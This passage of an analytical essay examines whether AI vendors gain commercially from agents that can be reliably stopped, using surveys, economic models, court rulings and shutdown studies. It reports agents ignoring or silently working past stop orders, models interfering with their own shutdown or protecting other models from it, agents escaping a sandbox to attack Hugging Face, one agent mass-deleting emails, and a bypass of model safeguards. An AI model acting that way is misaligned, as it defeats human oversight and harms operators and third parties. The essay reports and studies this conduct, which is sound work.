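EY warns that the differences are correlations and that organisations already getting results from agents may be investing more in control. A company that has decided to let agents make payments also has a strong reason to build better controls, and a company that is good at running software will tend to be good at both. EY (2025) found a similar correlation a year earlier in a survey of 975 executives, where respondents with real-time monitoring were 65% more likely to report improved cost savings, but that result doesn't establish the cause either.

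The chain of control also includes monitoring and a reversal procedure, and a company might get most of the benefit from those and very little from the ability to halt an agent. That would fit the weak result for the stop button in the SAP experiment.

Strong controls may encourage delegation, but the same figures show that most companies that delegate risky work do so without waiting for those controls. About 370 organisations in the sample let agents start financial transactions, and roughly 330 of them, or nine in ten, lacked the full chain. Some of those 330 could presumably halt an agent, but few had everything EY considers necessary to do it in time and clean up afterwards.

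Vendors could still gain a lot if better controls caused only part of the gap. In the competitive version of the earlier model, a vendor earned 10 from each customer, and a stop cost it 2 per customer. Suppose 21 of every 100 organisations use agents for payments, which earns vendors 210 without a stop. If better controls raised the number of organisations to 39, vendors would earn 8 from each, or 312 in total. They would break even at just over 26 organisations, which is about 30% of the rise from 21 to 39.

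The 10 and the 2 are invented. A full chain of control would cost more than a stop, but the vendor would not have to supply all of it. Telecoms companies and banks were the most likely to have the full chain, at 18% and 11%, while none of the 93 healthcare organisations had it. EY attributes this to the telecoms companies' and banks' round-the-clock operations centres and the rules they face on recovering from outages. A vendor can sell them an agent that is easy to monitor and halt, but the customer's own staff watch it at night.

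The barriers that executives report give less support to the commercial argument for stoppable agents. In EY's survey, 55% named agents' reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment. A vendor could respond to that concern by making the agent better instead of easier to stop.

General questions about trust are less useful because the answers depend so much on the wording. The consultancy Capgemini found that trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year (FutureCIO, 2025). In a 2026 survey for the software company SAS, 66% of 2,700 decision-makers said they trusted "agentic AI", and nearly 90% said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions (Semafor, *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*, 2026). At least some companies therefore use agents that their executives don't trust, perhaps because they limit the agents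 to work where trust hardly matters.

### What happens after an incident

If companies cared about being able to stop agents, we might expect them to cut back after an agent did something it shouldn't. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had at least one problem or near miss in the past year that required somebody to intervene or put something right. But EY didn't measure severity, so we can't tell which companies had a scare and which had a disaster.

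Of the 1,204 respondents whose agents had taken a wrong action, 37% said that at least one such action had taken effect and needed correcting. Organisations with the full chain of control had problems just as often as the others, but 77% of them had caught every wrong action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. One would expect this if the controls help people catch mistakes but don't make the agents any better.

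Incidents don't seem to stop most companies from expanding their use of agents. In EMA's survey, 65% of organisations reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Yet 46% were scaling agents across several departments, and another 31% were moving prototypes into production. These groups must overlap, so at least 42% of organisations, or nearly two thirds of those that reported an incident, were still expanding their use of agents.

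But most of these incidents were near misses. Only 29% of organisations reported a measurable impact, and for them the same arithmetic shows only that the overlap is at least 6%. The companies that agents harmed may have pulled back without these figures showing it. When EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, 19% of respondents said they were on hold indefinitely and 12% said their organisation had abandoned them. But a pilot can fail because it is expensive or useless, not only because it is dangerous.

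*AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. IBM, which commissioned the survey, sells AI governance software. A new policy might restrict what agents can do, or it might only add paperwork.

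The clearest sign that companies are becoming more cautious comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys its own readers and panel members. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either let them make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were building towards this within a year. In August the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

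A 19-point fall in one month is hard to trust. The August survey had only 140 respondents, including some whose organisations used no autonomous agents, and it reached a different group of volunteers from July's, so the fall doesn't show that any company changed its policy or plans. August's larger share of respondents with the final say on buying AI doesn't explain the fall, because the figure dropped even further among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The headline figure also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk agents or changes and 24% were working towards it, so much of the fall could come from cancelled plans.

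Bad experiences may have contributed, though VentureBeat's data don't establish a cause. Among respondents whose organisations test agents and AI features before release, 61% said at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

VentureBeat measured whether companies want to approve an agent's changes, not whether they want to be able to stop it. Wanting to approve changes is compatible with programmers' dislike of permission prompts, because a company can review a finished change once, whereas a programmer may face dozens of prompts in a session.

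### What companies pay for

A company that says it wants control may still refuse to pay for it. The most convincing evidence that companies will pay would be a contract that requires the vendor to show that its agent can be halted, a higher price for agents that pass this test, or a sale lost because an agent failed it. Surveys of priorities and budgets are weaker evidence, but they do show that companies accept some trade-offs for control.

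In an American survey that EY (2026) published on 8 December, senior leaders were willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor. This supports the commercial argument more directly than a general wish for control would, because the leaders recognised the trade-off. However, the finding combines three goals, so governing agents may account for only a small part of the overheads and delays they would accept. The overheads might also be spending on their own staff and software, which would earn the agent's vendor nothing.

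Companies would prefer control that doesn't slow them down. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of decision-makers said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same percentage said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of those who wanted more speed also wanted more effective control. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of respondents, while deploying AI as quickly as possible was among the highest priorities for 26%.

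This counts in favour of stop controls, which don't hold up the agent's work as permission prompts do. But the survey asked about approving, monitoring and controlling AI together, so a company could agree that it needs to improve all three without having thought about stopping an agent.

VentureBeat asked which single investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most over the next year. In August, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for observing agents in production, 21% chose automated tests and 11% chose safety and policy evaluation. None of the options was a better way to halt an agent, so the answers can't measure demand for one.

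Some of the money companies spend on controlling agents goes to firms that don't make the agents. Salt, for example, sells a product called Agentic Detection and Response. The existence of such products suggests that at least some customers will pay to detect and contain a misbehaving agent and don't expect the agent's vendor to do it for them.

This is a problem for the premise that a vendor gains more from a stop than the stop costs it. In the earlier model, the vendor had to capture about 7% of a stop's value to cover its cost, but a customer who has already bought a way to halt any agent from outside will pay little for a second one. The vendor could still gain indirectly without building stop controls, because a customer with good controls from a security firm may use the vendor's agent for more work, as long as the agent doesn't interfere with those controls.

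## Whether buyers can tell that an agent will stop

A vendor can charge for a reliable stop only if customers can tell it from an unreliable one. This is hard because a broken stop button looks like a working one until somebody needs it, and companies tend to overestimate how well their existing controls work. Buyers can check quite a lot about a control that works from outside the agent, but much less about how the agent itself will respond to a stop order it has some reason to ignore.

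### Why a good stop may earn nothing extra

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained why nearly new cars sell for so much less than new ones. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, and buyers offer even less.

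In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at every other price. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

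The earlier model shows how this could happen with stop controls. Suppose half of all vendors sell an agent whose stop works 95% of the time, and the other half sell one whose stop does nothing. For the customer with 3,000 at risk, the task is worth 37.6 with a good stop but about −14 with a stop from a randomly chosen vendor. The customer therefore rejects every vendor, including those with good stops, until more than about 63% of vendors have one. A vendor that repairs its stop slightly raises the expected value of buying from any vendor, so its rivals benefit without paying anything. Akerlof makes the same point about quality in general.

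But people buy a used car once, while they use an agent every day. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt about one turn in eleven, so they would soon notice a broken interrupt key. Akerlof's argument is therefore weak for everyday interruptions but much stronger for rare situations in which an agent has a reason to keep going, since a customer may not encounter one until there is a lot to lose.

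*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the lemons argument for AI systems in an experiment with 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, participants had to judge a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review, and could do it themselves or pick one of ten AI systems to do it. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants knew nothing about the systems, and some saw an accuracy score that exposed two thirds of the lemons.

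The scores helped people avoid lemons, but people delegated no more often than before. Another group, which had full information in a market where nine systems in ten were lemons, delegated 58% of their decisions, compared with about a third among people with less information in the same market. If stop controls work similarly, partial test results would move customers towards vendors with better stops but might not increase delegation overall. This is only suggestive, because participants were judging accuracy rather than stop controls, at a fixed price and with pennies at stake.

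### What a buyer can test

The database company could run an agent on a copy of its database and halt it at random moments. Each time, it could check whether the process and any subagents and scheduled jobs end, how long this takes, and whether the application can still read the tables afterwards. If 59 halts in a row succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the stop works at least 95% of the time. It would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be equally confident that the stop works at least 99.9% of the time.

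Those figures apply to a real emergency only if it resembles the tests. It is harder to find out whether an agent will obey a stop message when it has nearly finished its task, doubts that the order is genuine or has conflicting instructions. The company has to think of these situations before it can test them, and the agent may behave better if it recognises a test. The vendor may also replace the model a month later.

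Testing can mislead even an expert like Summer Yue. TechBriefly (2026) reports that her OpenClaw agent behaved well on a test inbox for weeks before it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records repeated failed attempts to stop it remotely.

Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Most accounts rely on what Yue posted, so the number of emails deleted is uncertain, but no account suggests that the typed messages stopped the agent.

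According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Losing her instruction to wait would explain why the agent began deleting without approval, but not why her later messages had no effect. The model may have read them and carried on, or the software may not have delivered them in time, but killing the processes stopped the agent either way.

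Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Sending a stop message while the agent worked through a large, disposable inbox might have exposed the problem. The case is therefore only weak evidence that buyers can't test whether an agent will stop, though it suggests that many won't run such a test.

### How often models stop when told

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *ShutdownMod*, published in October. They inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six versions of the order that ranged from a plain request to a notice that the task's budget was nearly gone. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from the operator.

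Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4%. Biyani and colleagues also ran two versions without the signature check. In one, the order to stop was genuine but the model could not confirm it. In the other, they planted fake orders in files and other data that the agent read while working, so the right response was to ignore them. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

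| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

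Most of these models stop reliably enough for the customer modeled earlier, who assumed a stop that works 95% of the time. But the results depend heavily on the software around the model. Fable 5 always complied when it could check the signature, but failed to comply almost a quarter of the time when it couldn't. Without the check, Qwen would be too unreliable for the customer with 3,000 at risk, who needs a stop that works at least 60% of the time. A model's published compliance rate may therefore be a poor guide to how reliably it stops in a product that delivers stop orders differently.

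The rate also varies by task. Qwen did better than DeepSeek on SWE-bench, where it failed to comply in only 0.9% of tests, but worse on Terminal-Bench. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop.

Doubt about who sent the order explains only some of the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine, and the agents often wrote that the task came first. In nearly a fifth of the failures in those sessions, though, the agent agreed to stop but picked the option for postponing, which looks more like confusion than resistance. In the two benchmarks, agents that failed to comply mostly kept working without saying that they were refusing, so a customer who watches only for stated refusals would miss most of the failures.

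These rates could be too low if models behave better when they suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript was a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), while both benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or higher. The study also covered only programming work. The models had no chance to prevent a stop order from arriving, so an agent that avoided such orders by talking its operator out of them would have had a perfect score.

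A smaller study of mostly older models, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), found much less compliance. When a halt notice appeared in the output of a tool they were using, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%), and 20 of those 28 were with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an earlier experiment with two OpenAI models, neither ever mentioned a notice placed in a command's output. When the same notice arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the task first. Seeing an agent acknowledge a stop order in a demonstration is therefore poor evidence that it will obey.

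### The dispute over what the measurements show

Researchers disagree about whether such results show a tendency to resist shutdown or just unclear instructions. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once 84% of the time when it was told in advance to allow a shutdown. When it was also told that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and two OpenAI models also complied every time.

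The Google DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to finish their task and didn't know which instruction took priority. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. One commenter replied that an agent which sees shutdown as an obstacle to its task is exactly what people should worry about, even if clear instructions currently override that reasoning.

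Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind researchers had found almost no risk of sabotage when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found AI models protecting other models from shutdown, and team member Dawn Song said the team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance.

If unclear instructions are the main cause, a customer can easily make an agent more stoppable by writing clearer ones. The results from Biyani and colleagues partly support this, because non-compliance usually fell a lot, though not to zero, when models could confirm the order. An agent that keeps altering the wrong table does the same damage whatever its reason, so a buyer mostly needs to know how often this will happen. That depends on the wording, model and task, so it is hard to learn from a vendor's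 product page.

### Ways to show that a stop works

Published test results would help most if they came from work like the customer's own. Biyani and colleagues' method works on any recorded session, and they have released their code, so the database company could test an agent on its engineers' past work. If vendors choose which results to publish, they can pick the setting in which their agent does best. A useful test also has to count both ignoring real stop orders and obeying fake ones. A ranking based only on obedience would overrate Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had one of the lowest rates of non-compliance without a signature check but stopped for 26 of the 32 fake orders.

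General promises help buyers much less. In 2024, news outlets reported that 16 AI companies had agreed to a "kill switch". Hemingway (2026) points out in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* that their commitments never use the phrase. The companies voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. That promise doesn't give a customer any way to halt a running agent.

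Certification can work when an independent body checks something that matters. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that restaurants became cleaner, and customers moved to better ones, when hygiene grades were easy to see. Public ratings of healthcare providers also influenced patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to avoid risky patients. A vendor might similarly train its agent to pass the certifier's test without making it easier to stop in other situations.

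A checklist that only confirms a control exists does not show buyers whether an agent will stop. myctrl.tools' *Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, requires that authorised people have a way to halt an agent immediately, but it sets no test, time limit or acceptable failure rate. Yue's setup would arguably have qualified, since she could kill the processes once she reached the computer. A certificate would be more useful if it named the version tested and recorded how often the agent halted, how quickly and in what state.

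A warranty makes the vendor pay when its stop fails. A summary of Akerlof's argument on adambrown.info lists warranties, brand names and certification among the remedies for the lemons problem. Suppose a vendor promises to pay 1,000 if a customer presses stop in time and the agent carries on. With the earlier numbers, payouts would cost the vendor 2 per task if the stop works 95% of the time, and 40 if the button does nothing. The vendor in the earlier model earned 5.6 per task from its stop, so it could afford the promise only if the stop worked. Customers could then treat the warranty as evidence that it does. This requires logged proof of when somebody pressed stop, and the warranty would be much weaker evidence if the vendor capped its payouts at a month's fees.

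Insurers face the lemons problem as sellers, because they can't tell which customers are riskier. Akerlof argues that when an insurer can't tell who is healthy, raising the price drives away healthy customers and leaves the insurer with sick ones. Suppose an insurer covers companies with 3,000 at risk, and half of them have a good stop. Companies with a good stop expect to lose 47.4 per task and the rest expect to lose 150, so a single break-even price would be 98.7. Companies with good stops would pay about twice their expected loss, and many would leave. If the insurer inspected the stop, it could charge each group its own rate, and a company that proved its stop worked would pay about 100 less per task than one without a good stop.

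A discount that large would give customers a strong reason to buy an agent that stops reliably. But an insurer would have to examine the customer's monitoring and staffing as well as the agent, so part of the discount would reward the customer's good management. Actual insurance policies that cost less for companies with a tested stop would be much better evidence for the commercial argument than this calculation.

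The most promising remedy is a stop that does not need the agent's cooperation. Hemingway recommends keeping stop controls outside the agent's reasoning. Munirathinam tested a stop that ended the agent's run as soon as a halt signal appeared. It worked in all 120 trials, with no false alarms in 60 others. It was almost certain to work, because the program gave the model no further turn in which to decide whether to stop. Buyers can also check this kind of stop much more easily, because they can test it like ordinary software without having to predict what the model will do.

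Outside controls work only while the agent stays within their reach. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to realise that its own agents were responsible. If an agent could do something like this, the buyer again has to judge whether it would try.

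### A stop that the law requires

A law can reduce customers' need to check for themselves by setting a minimum standard for every vendor. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards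 before the requirements begin. An agent that only edits a company's code or database would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

Where the duty applies, vendors can't sell an agent without a stop function. They also can't charge extra for it, because every legal rival has one too. This resembles the competitive version of the earlier model, in which vendors gained only from customers who would otherwise have refused to buy. Meeting the standard early might win some contracts with companies preparing for 2027, but that advantage would disappear as rivals caught up.

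The alignment tax also becomes negative almost by definition, because a vendor can't legally sell an agent without a stop. A profitable vendor then earns more with the stop even if no customer cares about it. High sales of stoppable agents in a regulated market would therefore be poor evidence that customers trust them more.

A legal minimum could still increase trust by removing the worst products, if someone checks that the stop buttons work. Article 14 sets a goal without a failure rate or a time limit, so its effect will depend heavily on the technical standards and their enforcement. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may restart. If regulators accept any button labelled "stop", buyers will face the same lemons problem among compliant products.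 A vendor could then still stand out by exceeding the minimum, but only if buyers could verify that it had.

Perez also gives a reason to think that such a duty could matter for agents. Two AI models classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, they mostly lacked clear authority to step in.

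### Harm that a stop leaves behind

Even a stop that everyone can verify does not undo what the agent has already done. Yue killed the agent's processes, but that did not restore the deleted emails. Smith (2026) writes in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Perez recommends planning separate measures to contain and repair the harm when a stop comes too late or halts only part of a system.

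This objection limits what a customer should pay for proof that a stop is reliable. If a prompt stop prevented only 45% of the possible loss instead of 90%, the customer with 3,000 at risk would refuse the agent even if the stop never failed. That customer would do better to spend the money on backups, narrower permissions or delays before an action takes effect. Buyers can also check some of these more easily. For example, a company can restore a backup and see whether its records come back.

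Even with containment, an agent may still need to be stopped. A backup can restore a damaged table but can't recall an invoice the agent has emailed to a customer, and the agent may send thousands more if nobody stops it. Repairs are also difficult while the agent is still making changes.

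## Stop controls held by the vendor or a government

A reliable stop control is good for a company that decides when to use it, but if someone else decides, the company can lose its agent halfway through a job for reasons unrelated to the job. Two disputes in 2026 showed how this can happen. In March the US military excluded Anthropic's models, partly because of what Anthropic might do to the models, and in June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models from all its customers.

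### Who can halt an agent

The user can interrupt a task. The customer's administrator can revoke an agent's credentials or switch it off for the whole company. The vendor can suspend an account, withdraw a model or train the next version to refuse certain requests. A government can order the vendor to do any of this, or forbid customers to use the product. Legal requirements for a stop control, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, give that control to the people overseeing the system but don't determine who else can halt it.

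Users and administrators work for the customer, so they will usually stop the agent only when that helps the customer. A vendor or government has its own reasons for stopping an agent, such as protecting other people or winning a dispute. The limited evidence that control encourages delegation is about stops controlled by users and administrators.

In the earlier model, the database company's own stop raises the limit on what it should risk on a delegated task to about 5,380. Suppose the vendor also cuts the agent off without warning during one task in a hundred, and the half-finished work costs the company half of what it had at risk. The limit then falls to about 4,070, and the value of a task with 3,000 at risk falls from 37.6 to about 22.

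The vendor's stop could still be worth having if it caught trouble that the company missed. It would have to raise the chance of catching trouble in time from 80% to about 92% to make up for the interruptions.

The rate of one task in a hundred is hypothetical, and vendors withdraw whole models far less often than that. But a withdrawal interrupts every task that uses the model at once, so the loss is greatest for companies that delegate the most work.

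### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

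In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Department of War, and set a deadline. Anthropic refused, and the Department designated it a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying military systems directly or through contractors.

The Department objected to limits in the contract, to refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude, and to Anthropic's power to shape future versions, rather than to a stop button. However, a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The California court found that nobody had rebutted this. Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, or see how the Department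 used it. The government then dropped the shut-off warning and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage an update.

Anthropic was therefore defending its place as a supplier by arguing that it could not stop its own product. A stop control can be a reason not to buy if the vendor holds it, although vendors would normally want to advertise one that the customer holds.

On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.

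Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held a supplier can be a risk under this law without a bad motive. The majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

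The California court had reached the opposite result on 27 August about a separate designation under a narrower law, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The court saw no reason to expect sabotage, noted that many IT vendors could hide unwanted functions in an update, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with those conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two rulings can stand together.

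Neither dispute is over. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

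The Department's behaviour is poor evidence of what ordinary customers fear. Since March 2025, it had used a version of Claude made for national security work, with both restrictions in place, and it had granted Anthropic a top secret clearance. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a customer faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, and a company could have it about an agent that runs its payments. The case also suggests that removing the vendor's off switch doesn't end the customer's dependence on the vendor, because the customer will want the next version.

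### The withdrawal of two models in June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans, because it can't reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The order probably relied on export controls, which let the government impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect. Rozenshtein calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

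Anthropic and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that customers got the models back on 1 July.

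Customers therefore went without Anthropic's two best models for almost three weeks. The order covered only those two, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Customers could have switched to an older Claude model or another vendor, so for many the loss was probably limited to the work of switching and using a somewhat weaker model. A company whose agent was halfway through a database migration when access ended that Friday evening could have lost much more.

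Nobody knew on 12 June how long the models would be unavailable, so customers had difficulty deciding whether switching was worthwhile. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order, too early to measure how customers responded, but thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The most useful evidence would be how much work customers moved elsewhere and did not bring back in July, and whether foreign customers moved more than American ones.

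### Do buyers leave because they might be cut off?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides some evidence that government action against a vendor can drive customers away. Before a judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about them, many worried about being associated with the company, according to the California court. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many tried to end it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

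These customers feared the government, not a stop control held by Anthropic. The figures come from Anthropic, which had good reason to stress the damage because it was asking a court for relief, though the government did not dispute them. An anxious inquiry also doesn't necessarily mean a lost sale. In the EY survey published in December, leaders said they would accept extra costs for goals that included depending less on a single vendor, which suggests that the worry extends beyond government contractors.

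A customer can reduce its dependence in several ways, but each leaves somebody else with some power over the agent.

| Arrangement | Who outside the company could still cut it off | What another order like June's would do |
|---|---|---|
| One model on the vendor's servers | The vendor, or a government through the vendor | End access within hours |
| Models from two vendors | Either vendor, but only for its own model | End access to whichever models the order names |
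| A domestic vendor | The vendor, or the customer's own government | End access if the customer's own government gives the order |
| A downloaded model on the company's machines | Nobody directly, though a law could forbid its use | Leave the existing copy running, but perhaps block new versions |

Buying from a domestic vendor protects a European company from an American order, but it did not protect Anthropic's American customers, who lost access in June because of their own government.

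A customer has the most control when it runs a downloaded model, because it can end the process at any time and nobody else can. For the customer with 3,000 at risk in the example above, that control would be worth about 15 per task, so it should accept a weaker model if the weakness costs it less than that. But a company that stays on an old copy will fall behind, which is the problem the appeals court described. If it takes new versions, it still depends on whoever trains them.

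### What a vendor's stop is good for

A stop control held by the customer protects the customer, but a customer who is using an agent to attack somebody won't want to use it. If Sacks was right about Fable 5, the dangerous users were customers, and only the vendor or a government could have stopped them. Third parties may also be unable to stop an agent themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face could defend itself but could not switch the agents off.

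Vendors can also notice faults that no single customer would recognise. Suppose a new version has a fault that affects each customer about once in 10,000 days. A single customer would wait 27 years on average to see it. A vendor with 100,000 customers would see about ten cases a day and could withdraw the version from every customer.

A vendor's stop control depends on the vendor being able to see what its agents are doing. According to the California court, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The military version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. This makes the Department more independent of Anthropic, but it also loses Anthropic's monitoring as a second check.

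Much of the protection from a vendor's stop control goes to third parties and other customers, so a customer has little reason to pay for it. Each company would like the vendor to be able to halt other companies' agents but not its own. That may justify a law requiring vendors to keep this power, but it doesn't make the power a selling point.

### Dividing the power

A notice period would let customers finish work in progress and find a replacement. The Department gave itself this protection by allowing up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic complained in a filing that the Department also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. A vendor could promise customers similar notice before withdrawing a model for commercial reasons.

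Six months is too long if the model is helping people break into hospitals, so any such promise needs an exception for emergencies. But an exception can be used so often that the rule rarely applies. The 2018 law normally requires the government to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but allows a delay when national security is urgent. The Department claimed urgency, and the appeals court held that any error was harmless because Anthropic got its chance to respond afterwards. A customer might therefore want the vendor to pay compensation if an emergency cut-off turns out to be unjustified. But no promise from the vendor would have kept Fable 5 running against a government order.

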